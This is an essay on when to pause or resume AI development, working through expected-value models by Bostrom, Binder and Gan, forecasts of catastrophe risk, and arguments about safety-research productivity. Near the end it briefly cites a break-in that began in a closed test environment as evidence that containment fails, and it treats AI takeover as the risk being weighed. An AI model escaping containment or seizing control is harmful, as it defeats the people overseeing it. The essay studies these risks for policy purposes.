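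The deadline of 2100 also matters. The median skeptic saw a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The median concerned participant saw a 40% chance. A skeptic who thinks the danger is centuries away can reasonably oppose a pause today because people will have plenty of time to stop later. That argument doesn't depend on AI being safe, and a finding that powerful AI will arrive much sooner would undermine it.

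The participants considered the possibility that countries would enforce a pause of at least six months by 2030. If that happened, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 9%, compared with about 22% if it did not. The skeptics' median would barely change, from 0.10% to 0.09%. The concerned may have thought that the pause itself would make AI safer, or that a world able to agree on one would probably handle AI well in other ways. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants' forecasts reflected the second kind of reasoning, so the difference is not an estimate of how much a pause would reduce the risk.

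To test the argument about extreme views directly, researchers would also need to ask participants how low the risk would have to be for them to favor resuming AI development. The institute already knows how to ask people what they would believe after a finding. With both answers, researchers could count how many people would change their choice after some plausible finding, and check whether those people are the ones with moderate views.

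## Can a pause be worth having if no finding would change the decision?

A pause can be worth having even if no finding would change the decision, because research can solve alignment problems as well as measure how hard they are. Likewise, the car buyer who saw a tow truck pull the car out of a river had no use for a mechanic who only inspects gearboxes, but would have plenty of use for one who replaces them.

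Safety research provides information about how hard alignment is, and it produces methods that make AI less likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument about extreme views applies only to the information. Better methods can be worth waiting for even if they don't change anyone's view of how hard alignment is.

Suppose again that success is worth 1 and catastrophe −9, and that a person puts the risk of resuming today at 90%. A study that is right 90% of the time is worth nothing to her. But suppose she also expects alignment work to halve the risk every two years. After ten years the risk is 2.8%, and resuming is then worth 0.72 on average, compared with 0 for staying paused forever and −8 for resuming today. She learns nothing unexpected during those ten years, and she could set the date for resuming now.

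The same study is worth nothing to an optimist who puts the risk at 1%, because no finding would change her decision to resume. She expects to gain 0.9 by resuming now. But if a year of safety work would halve the risk, resuming after that year would be worth 0.95, before subtracting the loss from delay. She should wait if the delay would lose less than about a twentieth of the value of success.

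A pessimist who is confident that resuming AI development today would end in catastrophe can't consistently expect evidence to persuade her otherwise. But alignment work changes the system that people would build, so she can still expect to favor building AI in twenty years, even though she believes it is far too dangerous now.

Developing safety methods and testing them overlap in practice, because somebody has to judge whether a new method works. A pessimist who thinks every current method will fail against a superintelligent system can't expect much from fixes or tests. To think a pause is worth having, she needs some reason to believe the research will improve.

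### How long to wait

Bostrom's 97% threshold applies to a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. In the next model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, people can choose the launch date. In this model, one in 40 people dies each year before the launch, and one in 1,400 dies each year after a successful one. Safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. Nobody receives any evidence beyond this steady progress, so waiting is valuable only because it makes AI safer.

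The table gives the delay that maximizes the average remaining lifespan of people alive today, for several starting risks. The last column gives the risk at which further waiting stops being worthwhile under the same assumptions.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 99% | Stop waiting at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | never launch | 97% |
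| 0.1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | 58.1 years | 93% |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years | 69% |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 0.5% |

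The best delay is longest when research reduces risk at an intermediate-to-slow rate. Suppose someone starts with a 50% risk. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by half a percentage point while 2.5% of people die, so she should launch now. If it removes 10% a year, she should wait more than nine years. If it removes 90% a year, the risk falls to 5% within a year, and she should launch before the end of the second year.

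In the model, never launching is best when the starting risk is 99% and research doesn't lower it. A 1% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 14 years of life, less than the 40 that people can expect without a launch.

For someone who puts the risk of launching now at 99%, a pause can be worth a lot even if it provides no information. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, she should wait 15.9 years and launch at a risk of 19%. The average person alive today could then expect to live about 780 more years, compared with 14 if people launch now and 40 if they never do.

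Some of the model's answers are hard to take literally. When each year of life counts 3% less than the year before and research removes only 0.1% of the risk each year, someone who starts at 99% risk should wait 825 years. At the model's constant death rate, about nine of the people now alive would still be alive to benefit, so for anyone who counts only existing people, the wait is effectively a permanent pause.

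Others think the model favors launching at too high a risk. In *The go/no-go model is not meant to show that a P(doom)*, part of the online discussion of the paper, a reader works through a case with a 50% starting risk and progress of 5% a year. Under the model, the launch happens when the risk is still 32%, which gives an average life expectancy of 774 years. The reader thinks this looks awful from even slightly outside the person-affecting view. Waiting another twenty years would cut the risk to 11%, but about half of the people now alive would have died by then, and the average would fall to about 624 years. The early launch is therefore right only if nothing counts except the lifespans of people now alive.

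Binder's rule for ending the wait compares the proportional yearly gain in the chance of success with b, the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity. If the risk p falls at a yearly rate s, the chance of success, 1 − p, rises by s × p a year, and the two sides of the rule are equal when

p = b/(b + s)

If the other dangers add up to 0.1% a year and research removes 10% of the remaining risk from AI each year, people should launch when that risk reaches about 1%. Someone who now puts the risk at 5% should wait about 16 years, and someone who puts it at 99% should wait about 44, so both would favor a pause now.

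If b is instead the ordinary death rate of 2.5% a year, the formula gives about 19%, which matches Bostrom's table. So the choice between launching at 1% and at 19% depends on whether people compare the AI risk with the end of humanity or with their own deaths. Binder's model also gives no reason to never launch as long as the other dangers persist, because a constant yearly chance of extinction would eventually destroy humanity.

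### What tests add

Bostrom also builds a model that separates the two jobs. It assumes that human-level AI already exists or will arrive by a set date. Safety research then speeds up for a while because researchers have the real system to study. The system's risk at that point is unknown, and is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, researchers run a test, and people decide whether to launch or keep working.

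Bostrom compares this with the same safety work without tests. Across eight scenarios, the tests raise expected utility by 0.06% to 3.6%. In one scenario, people with tests wait 14 months longer on average and launch at a risk of 20.6% instead of 22.9%. In another, they launch two years sooner, at a risk of 16.9% instead of 15.4%, because good results show they need not wait. The comparison shows that a long pause can be worthwhile when the tests are poor. It doesn't show that information is generally worth little, since the gains are small partly because Bostrom assumed that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

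### If nobody knows how well safety research works

All these delays depend on how fast research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. Economists would call this rate the productivity of safety research, and Gan (2026) treats it as the main unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at almost all mental work. At full speed, a company gives 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capabilities research and 5% to safety research. The period then lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Three quarters of that risk comes in the last three months, when AI improves fastest.

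Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the danger of every later model by the same proportion. At Gan's baseline productivity, a month of research at the usual 5% share removes 8.3% of all later danger. The true productivity could be higher or lower, and a regulator has to write the rules before finding out.

The regulator promises to keep danger under a ceiling and to let no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival does not overtake. The ceiling allows about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe in any month from all companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Bringing it under the ceiling takes nearly six halvings of the danger, and at baseline productivity each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even if the company does nothing else. If productivity is below 57% of the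 baseline, no rule can keep both promises.

Gan proposes learning first. The company spends all its computing power on safety research for 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. Because the supply of computing power doubles every six months, development then takes an eighth of the company's computing power instead of half, and the rest also goes to safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the baseline. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at that minimum and 2% at the baseline.

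Customers get nothing for two and a half years, and over five years they lose 13% of the value of the company's services. Gan reports this loss alongside the risk without converting one into the other. A reader who accepts the 75% figure will probably find the loss small by comparison.

The 75% and most of the other inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues offered them only as an example and stressed that they were very unsure about how fast AI would improve and how hard alignment is. They suggested that a good system of outside risk assessment could cut the danger from 75% to 40%. Gan derived a productivity from this by assuming that such a system would work like a 12-month pause at the start and calculating how fast research must remove danger to reach 40%. No experiment supports the 8.3%, but the model shows what follows from each possible productivity, including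 those at which the regulator's promises are impossible.

### Findings that change the length of a pause

Someone who has already decided whether to resume today can still learn a great deal about when to resume. In Gan's model, if a regulator could rule out any productivity below the baseline, the policy that keeps both promises with the smallest loss of services would need 7.5 months of learning instead of 12, and would lose 4.1% of five-year services instead of 13%. However, the shorter policy leaves an 8% risk at the baseline, compared with 2% for the longer one. Someone who cares much more about the risk than about services might keep the full 12 months and use the finding to make AI safer.

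In Bostrom's model, someone who starts at 99% risk will not launch today, whatever a study of today's models finds. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that research removes 10% or 50% of the remaining risk each year. If she must fix a date without finding out which, her best choice is to launch in about nine and a half years, and the average person can expect about 911 more years of life. If she finds out first, she waits 15.9 years in the slow case and 4.9 in the fast one, and the average rises to about 991. Finding out therefore adds about 80 years to the average person's life expectancy, about twice what they have left now.

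An extreme prior about the danger of resuming today does not imply an extreme prior about how long to wait. A pessimist might object that researchers can measure the productivity of safety research only on today's models, so the measurement will mislead her in the same way as the safety tests. That is a real difficulty, but even a rough estimate of how much safer each year of work makes AI could be enough to choose between a pause of five years and one of fifty.

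### Why a late pause can do harm

Gan counts both the danger from each advance to a stronger model, which stops during a pause, and the danger from having a model of a given ability in use, which continues. Early in the period, the current model is fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead, so waiting adds little risk and new knowledge protects against a lot. A 12-month pause at the start, with the computing power from capability research moved to safety, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the company then follows its original path.

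From about month 16 of the 18, an extra month of pause at the usual level of safety research adds more danger than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and little remains to protect. The cutoff also depends on how the company uses its computing power. If the company uses all of it to serve customers, as in Lifland and colleagues' simplest proposal, safety knowledge grows at half its usual speed in Gan's model, and a pause stops being worthwhile at about month 15. If the computing power from capability research goes to safety, knowledge grows about twice as fast as usual, and a pause is worthwhile until nearly month 17. This favors pauses like the one Irving describes, which moves staff to alignment work.

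If safety research achieved nothing, even a steady slowdown would make catastrophe more likely. Stretching the 18 months to 30 by limiting capability research would raise the chance by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with a dangerous model at every stage.

These results count against Alexander's plan to save the pause for the last moment. Gan also tests a version of the plan's premise that research is most productive late. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best time to begin a 12-month pause moves to month 9, which is still only halfway through the period. The risk is then 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start.

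The harm from a late pause depends on Gan's assumption that, at full speed, half of the danger at any moment comes from the model already in use. If a company could study its strongest model while keeping it locked away, a late pause would look much better. The Hugging Face break-in, which began in a closed test environment, suggests companies can't yet rely on such containment.

### Reasons that need no research at all

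Someone who is certain that superintelligence will kill everyone can still value a delay for the extra years of life. At Bostrom's death rate, a ten-year delay gives the average person now alive about nine more years, even if nobody does anything useful with the time. The strongest pessimists want much more than this.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's scientists could solve alignment however long they had. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online resource for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say the problem looks solvable but people are bad at knowing when they have solved it, just as alchemists sincerely believed they were close to making gold. Yudkowsky and Soares want to use biotechnology to produce researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann. Such researchers might notice when they were fooling themselves, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect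 a large number of them to need years or decades to solve alignment.

Enhancement is meant to raise safety productivity and make expert judgment stronger evidence. It could justify a very long wait. Suppose the risk stays at 99% for thirty years while a new generation of scientists grows up, and then falls by 10% a year. In Bostrom's model, the average person now alive could still expect about 389 more years of life, nearly ten times as many as under a permanent ban. Most of those expected years come from the minority who live to see the launch.

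Yudkowsky and Soares call the plan very uncertain. They admit that people could reasonably worry about a team of geniuses seizing power, though they think well-designed institutions could prevent this. They also say the plan is no use while companies race, because even enhanced researchers could not solve alignment in a few years under pressure. They argue that people who dislike the plan can still join them in stopping the companies and settle the rest later.

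*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues in its online resources that a ban would not hold forever, because researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI or somebody would evade the rules. Keeping humanity at its present level permanently would probably require harsh control over what people think and do. On this view, the ban is worth having because it would last long enough for some other way forward to mature.

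A short pause can also give governments time to arrange a longer one. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their computing power and limit the share that goes to improving AI. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay the period of explosive progress by about a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty. In their view, the year would be valuable even if alignment researchers found nothing, but only if governments used it.

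Another reason to pause applies even to someone who expects alignment to be easy. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues that an aligned superintelligence would, by default, give a few company or government leaders dictatorial control. Its writer wants solutions to misuse and the concentration of power before anyone builds one, and also wants to avoid permanently locking in today's values. The post concedes that a worldwide pause would be hard to achieve and that campaigning for one may not be the most cost-effective response.

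In this argument, a pause changes the threshold for resuming without changing the risk. Suppose catastrophe is worth −9, and a person thinks success is worth only 0.5 because a small group would control the result. Her threshold is 0.5/9.5, or about 5%, so if she puts the risk at 7%, she wants to stay paused. If governments use the pause to agree on how to share control, success becomes worth 1 to her and her threshold rises to 10%. She then favors resuming, though her view of alignment hasn't changed.

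Haggstrom's demand that a solid majority of humanity consent before anyone takes the gamble would similarly stand even if the risk were small, and no laboratory result could satisfy it. People would need time to hear the arguments, and governments would need a way to ask for their consent. Some who worry about AI are nervous about involving the public, and Grace describes them as treating it like a wild god that nobody should wake. She thinks involving the public is not very dangerous.
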